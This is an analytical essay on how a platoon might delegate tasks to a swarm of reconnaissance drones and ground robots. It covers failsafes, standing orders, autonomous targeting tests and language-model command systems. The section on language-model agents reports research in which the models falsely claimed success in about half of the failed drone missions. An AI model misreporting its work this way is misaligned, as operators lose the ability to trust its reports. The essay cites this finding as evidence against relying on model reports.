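Returning is sensible for a hobbyist's drone, but it would let an enemy with a jammer send the platoon's whole air patrol home at once, possibly revealing where home is. If a drone lands in the wood, the enemy may capture it. If the drones carry on watching, they can keep recording, but nobody can see the results or give new orders. For robots without weapons, carrying on is probably best for a limited time. The drones could stay for ten minutes, then one could fly back far enough to deliver the group's reports. The ground robots can stay where they are and record.

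Designers also disagree about what should happen when failsafes overlap. PX4 chooses the more severe action, so if one failsafe triggers a return and another a landing, the drone lands. Auterion, a drone software company, documents a different rule. If a second failsafe triggers while the first is running, its software ignores the action chosen for the second and uses separate code, which may switch the drone to manual control. Switching to manual control makes sense for a pilot with one drone, but the platoon's operator has 39 other robots and can't control the drone manually if a lost link triggered the first failsafe.

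### The Hivemind test in Oklahoma

The American company Shield AI makes Hivemind, software for flying aircraft when jamming has cut off GPS and radio. Reports of a June 2026 test in Oklahoma presented it as a step towards swarms that can operate without either.

According to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*, the Hivemind software coordinated a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically, and several Hornets, faster aircraft made by Destinus. The team loaded mission plans before launch and sent changes during the flight, and the software adjusted the aircraft's paths. The V-BAT relayed radio messages between the ground station and the Hornets. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* adds that when a Hornet's target changed, it planned a new low-altitude route, accounting for threats that appeared along the way. The operator still decided whether to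 attack.

None of this shows that anyone jammed the aircraft. Defence Blog discusses jamming as something the design should withstand, and Shield AI's account of these flights reports no jamming. MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026) gives no jamming conditions, number of aircraft or failure rate.

The story nevertheless gained details as it spread. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a Ukrainian article with a headline about why the operator is no longer needed, describes the relay as working even when enemy jammers tried to block the signal from the ground. The article traces its information to Defence Blog, which reports no such jamming.

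The company's account therefore supports only the conclusion that Hivemind can replan routes for several aircraft when someone sends it new instructions over a working link. A lost-link reflex has to work when those instructions stop arriving. Shield AI (2026) says the project's next phase will evaluate repeatability and reliability.

A later test was closer to a reflex because it had a clear trigger and an automatic response. In July, L3Harris (2026) reported that drones on a live test range had detected and analysed electromagnetic threats and shared the data. Hivemind then sent the aircraft behind them through a safe zone without human input. The company did not say how many trials it ran or how many errors occurred, and the aircraft still needed a working network to share the warning.

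*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Hivemind also flew several US Air Force combat drones together. Shield AI's boldest claim about flying without a link is that Hivemind already pilots attack drones in Ukraine without GPS or communications. Those flights would be better evidence than the Oklahoma test if the company published how often they succeed.

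### When a robot should act first

The argument for delegating a response has three premises: the event happens faster than a person can react, the robot can recognise the trigger reliably, and a wrong response is cheap or reversible. A simple comparison shows how they fit together. Let q be the share of triggers that are false alarms, C the cost of responding to a false alarm, and D the expected cost of waiting for the operator when the alarm is real. Delegation is better on average when:

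q × C < (1 − q) × D

Suppose nine out of ten of a drone's swerves are for harmless leaves and the tenth is for a real branch. Each needless swerve uses 1 unit of battery and time, while failing to swerve for a branch loses the drone, worth 500 units. Each time the trigger fires, swerving wastes 0.9 units on average and waiting loses 50, so the drone should swerve even though its trigger is usually wrong. A response that wastes thousands of units when it is wrong would need a far more accurate trigger.

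Many urgent events give plenty of warning, so the need for speed is a weaker argument for automation than it looks. Software can predict a low battery ten minutes ahead and let the operator choose which drone to replace first. Christian Gutierrez of Shield AI, quoted by L3Harris, says that electronic warfare "moves at machine speed". That is a good reason to let a radio change frequency by itself, but it does little to justify automating the platoon's decision about what to do with a drone that has been out of contact for five minutes.

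Reliability is a bigger problem, because an enemy can trigger a reflex on purpose. Two people could herd Brooks's robot almost anywhere, including through doors, just by approaching it. If the platoon's drones back away from anything that comes within five metres, an enemy could push them off the north track with a few cheap drones.

False alarms may also coincide. If each drone makes one false evasion in 50 flying hours, six drones flying eight hours a night will together make about one a night, which hardly matters. But if fog confuses the type of sensor they all use, all six may evade at the same time and leave the approaches unwatched. Grosvenor and colleagues cite a similar concern in nuclear power, where a software fault can affect every identical copy of a system.

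How much a response disrupts the mission depends on what else is happening, and the robot usually has little information about that. The same swerve might delay an uneventful patrol by a second or spoil the only picture of an approaching enemy.

### Three hard cases

At 02:41 the drone following the truck detects something approaching fast, which could be an owl or an enemy interceptor. The drone drops behind the trees, and for 40 seconds nobody can see the truck. During that time the truck stops and several people get out. The drone can return to its position, but the platoon has no way to see what it missed.

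Reynolds's acceleration budget offers a partial solution. The drone first gets whatever acceleration it needs to escape, and the rest goes towards keeping the truck in view. If it can escape to either side, it should choose the side from which the camera can still see the road. The reflex should also send another drone to take over, and it should end as soon as the danger has passed. Sometimes no escape will preserve the view and there will be no time to ask the operator which matters more, so the operator can decide that before dark. With 30 small drones, it would be reasonable to order that watching the north track takes priority over the survival of the drone doing it, provided a crash would not endanger people.

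The banks of the southern stream bed block radio signals, so a drone on watch there loses its link. After ten seconds, its lost-link reflex takes it back towards the platoon. Its neighbour's spacing reflex then moves the neighbour into the gap, where it too loses its link and retreats. By then the first drone has regained its link, so it moves back. Each reflex makes sense by itself, but together they could keep the two drones changing places until their batteries run low.

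PX4's severity rule would not stop the loop, because neither drone has two failsafes active at once. Testing one drone's failsafes would not reveal the loop. One fix is to make it harder to resume a task than to leave it, for example by requiring two minutes of good reception before a drone resumes. The drone must then remember how long reception has been good, so the rule belongs in Gat's middle layer.

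Gat also recommends that low-level behaviours "fail cognizantly", meaning that they should at least detect when they are not doing their job. Brooks's robot had a module that did this when the pull of a goal behind a wall balanced the push of the wall and the robot stopped. The module detected that the robot was idle and started a search for another route. The platoon's software could count the swaps and, after the third, leave one drone recording in the stream bed and alert the operator.

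The last case is reporting, which looks like the safest reflex but can lead an officer to approve a target that nobody has checked. Suppose a ground robot automatically sends "hostile vehicle" and a map position whenever its recognition software is confident enough, and the network forwards the message to the artillery. Software there calculates how to aim the guns and adds the vehicle to a target list. The officer sees a named target with firing data attached, although the identification is only a guess about a warm shape. The officer can still refuse, but may assume that someone has already checked the picture.

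This chain can be short. In Shield AI's flights, the V-BAT sent target updates directly to a Hornet, which planned its new route without anyone editing it. The operator decided to attack after these automatic steps. In the platoon's case, a false alarm can now do more harm than one mistaken message would, because the truck may be full of farm workers.

The reflex should therefore report only what the sensors detected, such as "engine noise, one vehicle moving south", and attach the image. A person in the platoon should have to label the vehicle hostile before the report goes to the artillery. If labelling takes 30 seconds, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour will move about 330 metres, but the drones can keep it in view while the operator looks at the image.

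## Standing orders and how a swarm carries them out

Reflexes keep a drone out of the trees and bring it home before its battery runs out, but no reflex would send it to the north track. That takes a standing order. If a swarm is to follow one for hours with little supervision, the order needs six parts: an objective, an area, limits, conditions for acting, matters reserved for people, and an expiry. Before dark, the platoon's operator might enter this one:

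| Part | North track watch |
|---|---|
| Objective | Give the platoon leader at least three minutes' warning of any vehicle or group of people coming down the track. Use four ground robots, and keep three drones in the air. |
| Area | The track and 200 metres either side of it, from 500 metres to 3 kilometres north of the platoon. Stay out of the farmyard. |
| Limits | Fly no lower than 30 metres and no closer than 50 metres to a person or vehicle. Each robot may transmit at up to 0.5 megabits per second. |
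| Conditions for acting | If a vehicle is moving, the nearest drone keeps it in view and the others spread out to cover the gap. If there are two vehicles, follow the one nearer the platoon. If the radio link fails, carry on for ten minutes, then send one drone back with the reports. |
| Reserved for people | The operator decides whether a robot may leave the area or go closer than 50 metres. The platoon leader decides whether a vehicle is hostile and whether a report goes to the artillery. |
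| Expiry | 06:00, or when the platoon moves. Warn the operator 15 minutes before. |

To give the three-minute warning, the robots must detect a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour while it is still at least 2 kilometres away. The area extends a kilometre further, which gives them another 90 seconds to find the truck.

Limits and conditions are easy to confuse. A condition starts an action, while a limit applies whatever the robot is doing. If an engineer wrote the 50-metre rule as part of the patrol behaviour, the rule might stop applying when a drone switched from patrolling to following a truck.

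A reserved matter differs from a limit in that a person can give permission. The order must also cover what the drone does while it waits for an answer. Here the drone stays 50 metres away until the operator lets it go closer, as the operator did with the truck at 02:40.

### Commands, plans, intent and rules of engagement

A standing order has no finishing point, so the robots keep watching the track after they have reported a vehicle, whereas a one-off command such as "photograph the bridge" ends when the robot has the photograph.

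A standing order describes a result, such as keeping watch on a bend in the track, and leaves the software to choose the robots. If drone 7 won't start, another drone can go instead. A fixed plan sets out the steps in advance. For example, drone 7 takes off at 22:00, flies to the bend and hovers there until drone 8 arrives. Under that plan, the bend goes unwatched if drone 7 won't start.

Commander's intent is broader than either. *Mission Command*, the US Army's 2019 doctrine publication on how commanders direct their subordinates, describes it as a clear and concise statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. It is meant to let subordinates act without further orders, "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Suppose armed men walk through a field 300 metres from the north track. A sentry who knows that the platoon leader wants to avoid surprise will report them,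 even if the sentry's orders mention only the track. Software that applies the written order will not report them, because they are 100 metres outside the area the order covers. The operator therefore has to keep the intent in mind and notice when the order no longer serves it.

In US doctrine, rules of engagement are directives from a competent military authority that set out when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue fighting. They come from above the platoon, and the operator cannot relax them. An unarmed swarm cannot break a rule about opening fire, but the platoon leader may use its reports to decide whether a target meets the rules. The order therefore allows only a person to label something "hostile".

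### Calling a play

Writing all six parts from scratch for each approach would take a long time, especially under fire. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who study how people work with automation, borrowed a solution from team sports. A team rehearses its plays so that the captain can call one by name during a game and change a detail or two. Their *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007) describes Playbook, a prototype that lets an operator direct uncrewed aircraft in the same way.

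Playbook depends on the operator and the software sharing a description of each task, organized from general to specific. "Watch a road" might break down into reaching the road, dividing it into stretches, observing each stretch and replacing drones when their batteries run low. The operator can name only the top-level task and let the planning software fill in the rest, or go down a level and specify, for example, which stretch gets the best camera. The software checks whether the available robots can carry out the resulting plan.

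In this design the operator, not the software, decides how much authority to delegate. Each adjustment takes the operator's time, so a good play has defaults that usually need no changes.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested a simple version of Playbook in 2005 with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. In three experiments, participants supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team of the same size. They could call automated plays, steer individual robots by setting points on the map, or do both. Participants generally won more games, and won faster, when they could use both methods than when they had only one. In a related 2006 experiment, Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman found that people lost time whenever they switched strategy, but lost less with the flexible interface than with fixed automated behaviours alone.

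These results are decent evidence for letting an operator call a play and then adjust it, but much weaker evidence about standing orders. The games were short, the teams were small, and nobody had to discover that an order given hours earlier no longer made sense.

### How the OFFSET teams gave orders

Both contractors in DARPA's OFFSET programme built systems like this. Taranta and colleagues, from the Northrop Grumman team, drew on playbook designs and divided the work into three layers: tactics, "primitives" and algorithms. The operator chooses a tactic, which breaks down into primitives that individual robots carry out using algorithms. The team wanted people with no experience of robotics software to be able to write new tactics.

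The Raytheon BBN team's tactics included surveying a building, cordoning off an area, following another robot and exploring indoors. A central program called the dispatcher turned each tactic into instructions for particular vehicles. From the account by Adams and colleagues, an order to survey a building works roughly like this:

1. The operator points to the building on a virtual map and selects the tactic.
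2. The dispatcher looks up the equipment the tactic needs, which is a set number of drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Any model of drone will do if its camera points the right way.
3. Among the suitable drones, the dispatcher picks those close to the building.
4. Each drone plans its own route and replans as it flies. For some tactics the dispatcher keeps the vehicles out of each other's way, and for others they exchange positions and do it themselves.
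5. If a drone's battery runs low, another can take its place automatically. Drones that finish fly back to the launch area, while ground robots wait where they are.

If the tactic fails, a synthetic voice tells the operator so.

The operator could specify the vehicles for a job at three levels of detail. The most exact was by call sign. A label such as "north group" applied the order to every vehicle with that label, and a wildcard left the choice to the dispatcher. Adams and colleagues say that selecting vehicles explicitly gives great control but takes longer. It also raised the operator's workload in the field exercise.

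For the platoon, a weakness of the wildcard is that it can pull a robot off a job no other robot is doing. Suppose the operator wants a closer look at a bridge, and the nearest suitable drone is 200 metres away but is the only one watching the eastern wood. Another, fully charged, is on a pad 600 metres away. A dispatcher that considers only equipment and distance sends the first drone and leaves the wood unwatched. At 10 metres a second, the second drone would take only 40 seconds longer to arrive. The dispatcher should therefore consider what a robot would have to stop doing as well as how far it would have to fly.

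The Raytheon BBN team tested its mission plans in a simulator beforehand. Each plan listed roles, and once the team had switched on the vehicles, the software assigned whichever ones were available to those roles. A step could begin at the start of the mission, after an earlier step finished, or when a signal arrived. The operator's display showed a signal as a red button under a raised cover.

A typical plan had three phases: gathering information around the town, using it to locate an important target, and securing that target. The operator started each phase when conditions seemed right. The surveys in the first phase had a separate signal for each part of the town, which reduced the risk of drones colliding on their way out or back.

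Army doctrine has a similar arrangement called the on-order mission, which a unit receives in advance and carries out at a time its commander has not yet set. The platoon could prepare one for a withdrawal, in which ten drones fly ahead along the route south to look for ambushes. If the platoon had to leave quickly, the operator would press one button instead of composing an order.

Software could also issue these signals, so whoever writes a plan has to choose a person or a program for each gate. A person should clearly give the withdrawal signal, because a program could mistake a few moving drones for the start of a withdrawal and take away a third of the platoon's air patrol when the platoon most needs it.

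The dispatcher also needed a working radio link. The team's vehicles lost contact whenever a building blocked their line of sight to the base station. Taranta and colleagues point out that neighbouring robots in that system could not exchange messages unless both could reach the base station. Taranta's team used a mesh network, in which robots pass messages directly to each other. Jamming can break up even a mesh, so each of the platoon's robots should carry the whole standing order on board.

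OFFSET's operators were developers, but soldiers have since tried a simpler kind of delegation. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reports that Australian, American and British soldiers programmed the drones themselves in a trial on Salisbury Plain in England. A drone operator says the drones fly to a location and "pretty simple AI software" divides the sector between them.

### What a line on a map decides

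In January 2026 a small drone flew over a test range at Karlskoga in Sweden, found several objects, chose one and bombed it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a map a person had drawn. InternetUA, which identifies the drone as ALMA, reports that people also set the mission's parameters and pressed the start button, and that a standby pilot never had to step in. Nordic Defence Sector's *how the industrial giants will scale up* describes ALMA as a loitering-munition concept that BAE Systems Bofors is developing with smaller companies. A loitering munition is a drone that can search an area for a target before it attacks.

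The software that made the choice came from a company called Scaleout, whose *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) lists three kinds of target: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. The drone's camera software recognises an object and estimates its position. A formula then scores every object detected so far, using weights that people can set for the mission, and the drone heads for the highest-scoring one. It recalculates the scores throughout the flight, so it can change targets without asking anyone. If it loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

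So a person decided where the drone could look and which kinds of object counted as valuable, and the drone chose which object to attack. InternetUA reports that the drone ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, which is not one of Scaleout's three types. The vehicle may have been standing in for a missile launcher. Neither account explains the discrepancy, so it is hard to judge whether the drone identified its target correctly.

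The accounts also differ about the radio link. Scaleout describes a flight without a network connection, whereas InternetUA reports that the link stayed up throughout. The software evidently ran on board, but if InternetUA is right, the test did not show what the drone would do if it lost contact with its standby pilot.

It is also unclear how the map limited the drone, because Scaleout describes the scoring in some detail but mentions no boundary. The software may have rejected everything outside the boundary, or the flight's planners may simply have kept the drone over the right part of the range. The difference matters if a target drives across the boundary while the drone is following it.

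A boundary should be a hard limit, not one more weight in the scoring formula. Suppose a truck inside the line scores 66 points and a missile launcher outside it scores 84. A 10-point penalty for being outside the line would still leave the launcher ahead, 74 to 66. The rules engine that Grosvenor and colleagues propose avoids this by treating each hard limit as a veto, which excludes the launcher however high it scores.

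Position errors also make the line less exact. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5% to 5% when the drone estimates a target's position from a single camera frame, and 1 or 2 metres once it has combined many frames. If the percentage refers to distance, an object 400 metres away could be 20 metres from where the drone first places it. The operator should therefore draw the line inside the real limit, as with a geofence.

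A boundary can be perfectly enforced without the operator knowing what is inside it. The organisers of a test know which vehicles are on the range because they put them there. The platoon's operator can draw a box around the north track, but farm workers can still drive into it.

The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes a more detailed map. Commanders would give each area a risk class and a temporary limit on how much a machine may decide there. A well-certified system could attack a defined class of target by itself where there were no civilians or friendly troops, but the limit would be lower around a hospital. A drone would change its behaviour when it crossed a boundary or when the limit expired, without waiting for a message.

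This is better than a single boundary, and the platoon could use a version of it for cameras, allowing closer inspection on the open track than near the farmhouse. But the ceilings are reliable only if the information used to set them is accurate and current. An area with no civilians at 22:00 may have several by 02:00.

### When the order no longer fits

The north track order keeps the robots out of the farmyard because a family lives there. If the family leaves at 23:00 and enemy soldiers move in two hours later, the swarm will still avoid the place the platoon most needs to watch, and the operator will get no alert because no robot has looked there.

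A military that acts on out-of-date information can also endanger other people. Air Force Times reports that former military officials blamed people, not AI, for a strike on a school in Minab, pointing to stale data, curated by people, in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system. If they are right, better recognition software would not have fixed the underlying problem of old data.

One remedy is to store a reason and an expiry with each part of an order, instead of a single expiry for the whole. But the operator can't keep renewing everything. If the platoon's orders contain 12 restrictions and each needs confirming every two hours, the operator has to make six confirmations an hour. At 20 seconds each, these take only two minutes, but by the fortieth the operator will probably be tapping "yes" without thinking. Short expiries should be saved for facts that can change quickly, such as who is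 in the farmhouse. The software should also prompt the operator to review a restriction when events suggest it may no longer make sense, such as when a ground robot sees the family's car drive away.

An order is hardest to withdraw from a robot that is out of contact. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a reported Ukrainian test in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and attacked without a person making the final decision. The claim comes from a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If drones do operate this way, nobody can cancel their order after they cut the link, and it will expire only if the drones have an expiry condition stored on board.

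The platoon's robots also need version numbers on their orders. A drone may spend ten minutes out of contact in the stream bed while the operator changes the order. When it meets its neighbours again, both sides should adopt the newer version, or the old order could spread back through the swarm.

An order that is still current can also fail because the robots follow its wording too exactly. The north track order tells a drone to keep a moving vehicle in view. At 03:15 a van parks behind a barn 900 metres from the platoon. The van is no longer moving, so the drone goes back to its patrol and misses the six people who get out.

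The operator could change the order so that a drone stays with a vehicle until someone releases it, but then five parked farm vehicles would tie up five of the six drones in the air. If the drone stays for only ten minutes, a patient enemy will wait until it leaves. It is probably better to have the drone prompt the operator for a decision whenever a vehicle it is following stops than to keep refining the rule. That takes perhaps 30 seconds of attention, but few vehicles are likely to stop on the track at night.

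The operator could catch some of these mistakes before dark by rehearsing the order in a simulator, as the Raytheon BBN team did with its mission plans, and seeing how the drones respond to a parked van, a convoy or a decoy driving up and down. Rehearsal won't show how they respond to tricks that nobody thought to simulate.

Orders can also conflict with reflexes. Suppose a drone is following a truck 2 kilometres from its charging pad when its battery falls to 25%. The recharge reflex outranks the standing order, so the drone heads back to the pad while its replacement is still two minutes away.

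A drone that flies for 20 minutes on a battery uses 5% a minute. The flight home takes 200 seconds at 10 metres a second, or about 17% of the battery, so a drone that turns back at 25% has 100 seconds to spare. The order could lower the trigger to 20% while a drone is following a vehicle. This gives another minute of watching but leaves only 40 seconds in reserve, which is not much if the wind picks up. It is better to call the replacement at 35%, two minutes before the drone has to leave, so that there is no gap in watching and the reflex can keep its usual setting.

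If no replacement is available, somebody has to choose between saving the drone and keeping the view. An order may reasonably lower the recharge trigger until the drone has just enough charge to get home. Staying longer means losing the drone, and the operator can authorise that loss for the north track before dark.

### Forty robots, one radio network

The order lets each robot transmit at up to 0.5 megabits per second. If the platoon's radio network can carry 10 megabits per second, this limit causes no trouble on most nights, because only a few robots have anything to send. But if distant artillery sets off the recording reflex in all 40 robots at once, they need 20 megabits per second to send their video, twice what the network can carry. If only one of the videos is useful, the other 39 take up capacity it needs.

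Every robot has obeyed its limit, so a rules engine that checked each robot's transmission separately would approve all 40. The problem appears only in the total, which some part of the system has to track.

The crudest fix is to cut each robot's allowance to 0.25 megabits per second. This requires no coordination, but the video is worse and most of the capacity goes unused on a quiet night. Each robot could instead keep a guaranteed 0.05 megabits per second for short messages, which takes up 2 megabits per second across the swarm. The remaining 8 would carry four good video streams at 2 megabits per second each. A robot with something to show would borrow a stream from the platoon's computer for 30 seconds at a time. If it lost contact, its permission would lapse and the computer could lend the stream to another robot.

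The Raytheon BBN team also saved capacity by having its robots analyse pictures on board. Shane Clark, who led the company's OFFSET work, explains in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* that the robots never sent a raw picture, only a notification that it showed, for instance, a door or a hazard. This suited an exercise in which the robots read printed codes. The platoon's operator, however, needs to see the truck, so a robot should send the short message at once and the picture when the operator or the filter requests it.

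The same problem can arise with any limit that applies to each robot separately. If each drone may pass the farmhouse once an hour, a swarm of 30 could pass it every two minutes. The order should instead allow the whole swarm one pass an hour, and the drones should share a record of the time of the last pass. A drone that can't reach the others should assume that one of them has already made the pass.

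## Orders given in ordinary language

The platoon's operator has time to write a six-part standing order before dark. At 03:20, with a van parked behind a barn and six people somewhere near it, it would be much quicker to say: "Have a drone look behind the barn. If anyone's there, stay on them. If not, go back to patrol." A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can turn that into instructions for a robot. It can also produce the wrong instructions, so a careful design puts ordinary software between the model and the drones.

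### From a sentence to a plan

Majeed and Majid (2026), in *CommandSwarm*, describe a complete system of this kind for simulated swarms. The platoon could handle the barn order in much the same way:

1. **Interpret the request.** Speech software turns the operator's words into English text. A safety program rejects requests that are dangerous or have nothing to do with the swarm, and the language model works out what the operator wants.
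2. **Choose from a fixed list.** The model receives a list of every action and condition the robots support, such as "fly to a point" or "person in view", and may use nothing else.
3. **Write a structured plan.** The model produces a file in a set format, with no commentary around it.
4. **Check the plan.** A parser, an ordinary program that reads the file by fixed rules, rejects it if the format is wrong or an action is not on the list. The platoon's version should also check the limits in the standing orders, such as keeping 50 metres from people.
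5. **Show it to the operator.** CommandSwarm leaves this step out of its simulations, but Majeed and Majid recommend operator approval for sensitive tasks in the real world.
6. **Execute.** The robots' own software carries out the plan, and the model has no further part in it.

The faster of the two speech programs in CommandSwarm needed about four seconds per command, before the planning model had started. That delay hardly matters when the order is to look behind a barn, but it rules out spoken orders for anything a reflex should handle.

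### A behaviour tree for the barn

CommandSwarm's plans are behaviour trees, which arrange small steps in branches. Each branch ends in an action, such as flying somewhere, or a condition, which is a yes-or-no check. The nodes above these determine what runs next. A "sequence" node runs its steps in order and stops if one fails, while a "fallback" node runs its steps in order until one succeeds.

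The barn order might become this tree:

```
Sequence
    Action: fly to a viewpoint behind the barn
    Fallback
        Sequence
            Condition: person in view
            Action: keep the people in view from at least 50 metres
        Action: return to patrol
```

The drone flies to the viewpoint first. If its camera finds someone, the condition succeeds and the drone keeps watching. If it finds no one, the condition fails, which makes the inner sequence fail too. The fallback then moves to its second option, and the drone returns to patrol.

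A tree like this is short enough for a person to inspect, and a parser can check every node against the list, but no parser would find the fault in this one. If the six people walk under some trees, "keep the people in view" fails, so the fallback moves on and the drone returns to patrol just when the platoon most wants to know where they went. The operator said "stay on them", which a soldier would take to include looking for them. A better tree would try "search near the last sighting" before "return to patrol".

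### Getting the format right

Majeed and Majid tested eleven open models with between 6.7 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. These are small models, and the researchers compressed them further so that they could run on modest hardware. The first round used five short tasks, such as finding a target, approaching it and turning red. The three best models then went on to 50 new examples. One of them, Falcon3-Instruct-10B, also received extra training on 2,063 artificial pairs of orders and trees. The parser accepted this share of its plans:

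| Worked examples in the prompt | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% |
| One | 86% | 92% |
| Two | 94% | 98% |

The rejected plans contained commentary, broken formatting, missing parts or invented actions. Majeed and Majid emphasise the jump from 0% to 72% because users should not have to supply examples. But an engineer could put two examples in the prompt once, and the operator would never see them. According to the table, adding those examples helps more than the extra training.

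If the operator gave 40 orders in a night, the parser would reject about 11 of them at a 72% acceptance rate and about one at 98%. A rejection usually delays an order by only a few seconds, since the software can have the model try again.

A plan can be accepted by the parser and still be wrong. The researchers also measured how closely the wording of each plan matched a reference plan, but a plan that sends the drones south instead of north shares almost all its words with the correct one. They acknowledge that neither measure shows whether a plan would do what the user meant. They also did not separately test how well the safety program recognises dangerous orders.

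### Leaving the model in charge

CommandSwarm's model finishes its work before the robots move. Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, instead kept the model in charge for the whole flight. It read the drones' positions and called functions such as "take off", "go to" and "land" one after another, and no person stepped in. Six models each attempted four missions ten times, with ten simulated drones. The four that did best had these success rates:

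| Mission | GLM 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover an area, with a planning tool | 100% | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Cover an area, without the tool | 70% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Fly in a star formation | 50% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Read sensors and decide whether to irrigate | 90% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

The two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, rarely completed any mission.

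Iannoli and colleagues' scoring doesn't support their conclusion that GPT-5.2 covered the area better without the planning tool, because runs with the tool faced a stricter test. With the tool, every drone had to reach its assigned place, and the drones taking part had to land and switch off their motors. Without it, a run passed if at least one drone took off and later landed inside the area and no drones collided. GPT-5.2 often got drones to the right places with the tool but failed to finish the landing, so those runs counted as failures.

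The irrigation results are more worrying for a platoon. The task was to water the field if the average humidity was low or the average temperature was high. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%, no better than chance. GPT-5.2 tended to water when it shouldn't, and DeepSeek tended not to water when it should. A rule this simple belongs in a condition node, where ordinary software can apply it without interpretation.

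*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports a much larger test, but with one aircraft at a time instead of a swarm. The researchers scored 1,037 trials, all but 27 in simulation, using flight records instead of the models' own accounts. In the main experiment, eleven models attempted six routine missions, such as flying a square. Eight models had pass rates of at least 90% on the ArduPilot autopilot, and seven did on PX4. These rates are slightly high because the researchers repeated some failed trials after fixing faults in their software but never repeated successful ones for the score.

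The standard score also ignored how long the aircraft hovered in a mission that asked for about ten seconds. When hover time is counted, only one model reaches 90% on ArduPilot and three do on PX4. A model has no clock, so in this system it could wait only by calling another function, which typically took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds. Only 26 of 110 hovers lasted within two seconds of the requested time. An order that expires at 06:00 therefore needs a timer in ordinary software.

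The model reported success in 62 of the 124 failed trials. In 23 of those 62, it had misread a true message, most often "success", which meant that the aircraft had accepted a command to move, not that it had arrived. In another 34, nothing in the messages supported the claim. One model reported its mission complete in the same message that gave its position as 1,209 metres from the launch point. The platoon's software should therefore use the drone's measured position, not the model's report, to decide whether the drone has reached the barn.

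Ramos Silva and Burke also wrote a script with no language model. It passed all eight routine and safety missions it flew, and it was faster than the models and kept exact time. The models were more useful when the order left something to work out. In one such mission, they had to find the nearest hospital with a map service, fly there and return, and they succeeded in 37 of 51 trials. The platoon should probably keep a button for every order it can prepare in advance, such as the withdrawal, and use speech for orders like the one about the barn.

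### What stronger models would change

These experiments do not show what the best models can do now. CommandSwarm's models were small even when they were new. GPT-5.2, which appears in both other papers, is a generation behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Ramos Silva and Burke began their scored trials in August 2026, before Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out. Models like these two would probably produce badly formatted plans and make mistakes with simple rules much less often.

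But the strongest models run in data centres, and an enemy can jam the platoon's link to them. A model on the platoon's own computer would have to be far smaller. Ramos Silva and Burke ran three models of up to 8 billion parameters on a laptop, and none passed more than two of eight missions. They suspected that the list of 98 functions was too long for the models, so they tried shorter lists. Only one model clearly improved, and it passed just 8 of 15 trials. Small models have improved since, but those that run on a laptop will still be weaker than those that run in a data centre.

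A stronger model also can't determine which barn the operator means if the order doesn't make it clear, but it may be better at detecting that the order needs clarification from the operator.

### Invalid plans, misread orders and bad orders

A plan can fail because the robots can't run it, because it isn't what the operator meant, or because the operator meant the wrong thing. The first kind of failure is the least dangerous, unless the order was urgent, and software checks are very good at catching it. If the model invents an action called "look through wall", the parser rejects the plan and the drones carry on as before.

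Misread orders are harder to catch. Suppose there are two barns beside the north track, 900 and 1,600 metres from the platoon. The operator means the nearer one, but the model picks the farther one. The plan passes every check because it uses permitted actions in a permitted area. A check would catch the mistake only if the wrong barn were somewhere off limits, such as the farmyard. Speech recognition can also introduce errors. If the software transcribes "fifty metres" as "fifteen", the 50-metre limit exposes the mistake, but no limit would catch "fifteen minutes" transcribed as "fifty".

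None of the three experiments measured how often models misread ambiguous orders, and Ramos Silva and Burke say they did not test such orders. This is a serious gap, because soldiers in a hurry will give ambiguous orders.

Reading the plan back to the operator can catch a misreading, but only if the summary includes how the model interpreted the order. If there are two barns, "Sending a drone to look behind the barn" could refer to either. "Sending drone 12 to the barn 1,600 metres north", with the route drawn on the map, gives the operator a chance to notice if that is the wrong barn.

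*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. It shows the operator a short summary of the plan, the code the drones will run and, on request, the model's reasoning. The drones act only after the operator confirms. If the operator rejects the plan, the model writes a new one that takes the objection into account. Ten operators tried the system with three simulated drones. Compared with traditional command interfaces, it cut task completion time by about 64% and operators' ratings of their own workload by about 43%, and improved the success rate by 7%.

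Those are large gains in speed and effort, but they come from the whole system, so they don't show how many mistakes the confirmation step caught. Ji and colleagues say that confirmation completely removes the risk of the model introducing errors during execution. That is true only if the operator spots every error in the plan. Nobody in the platoon is going to read code at 03:20, so the operator would have to rely mostly on the map and the one-line summary.

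The model can also translate a bad order correctly. Suppose the operator says, "Send everything that's flying to the barn," and all six airborne drones leave their posts as ordered. If the van is a decoy, the enemy can now come through the eastern wood with no drone overhead. Repeating the order to the operator adds little, because the operator already knows what it was. It would help more to describe the consequences, such as "This leaves the wood and the stream bed without drones for eight minutes." Software can calculate that from the drones' positions, but it can't tell whether the van is a decoy.

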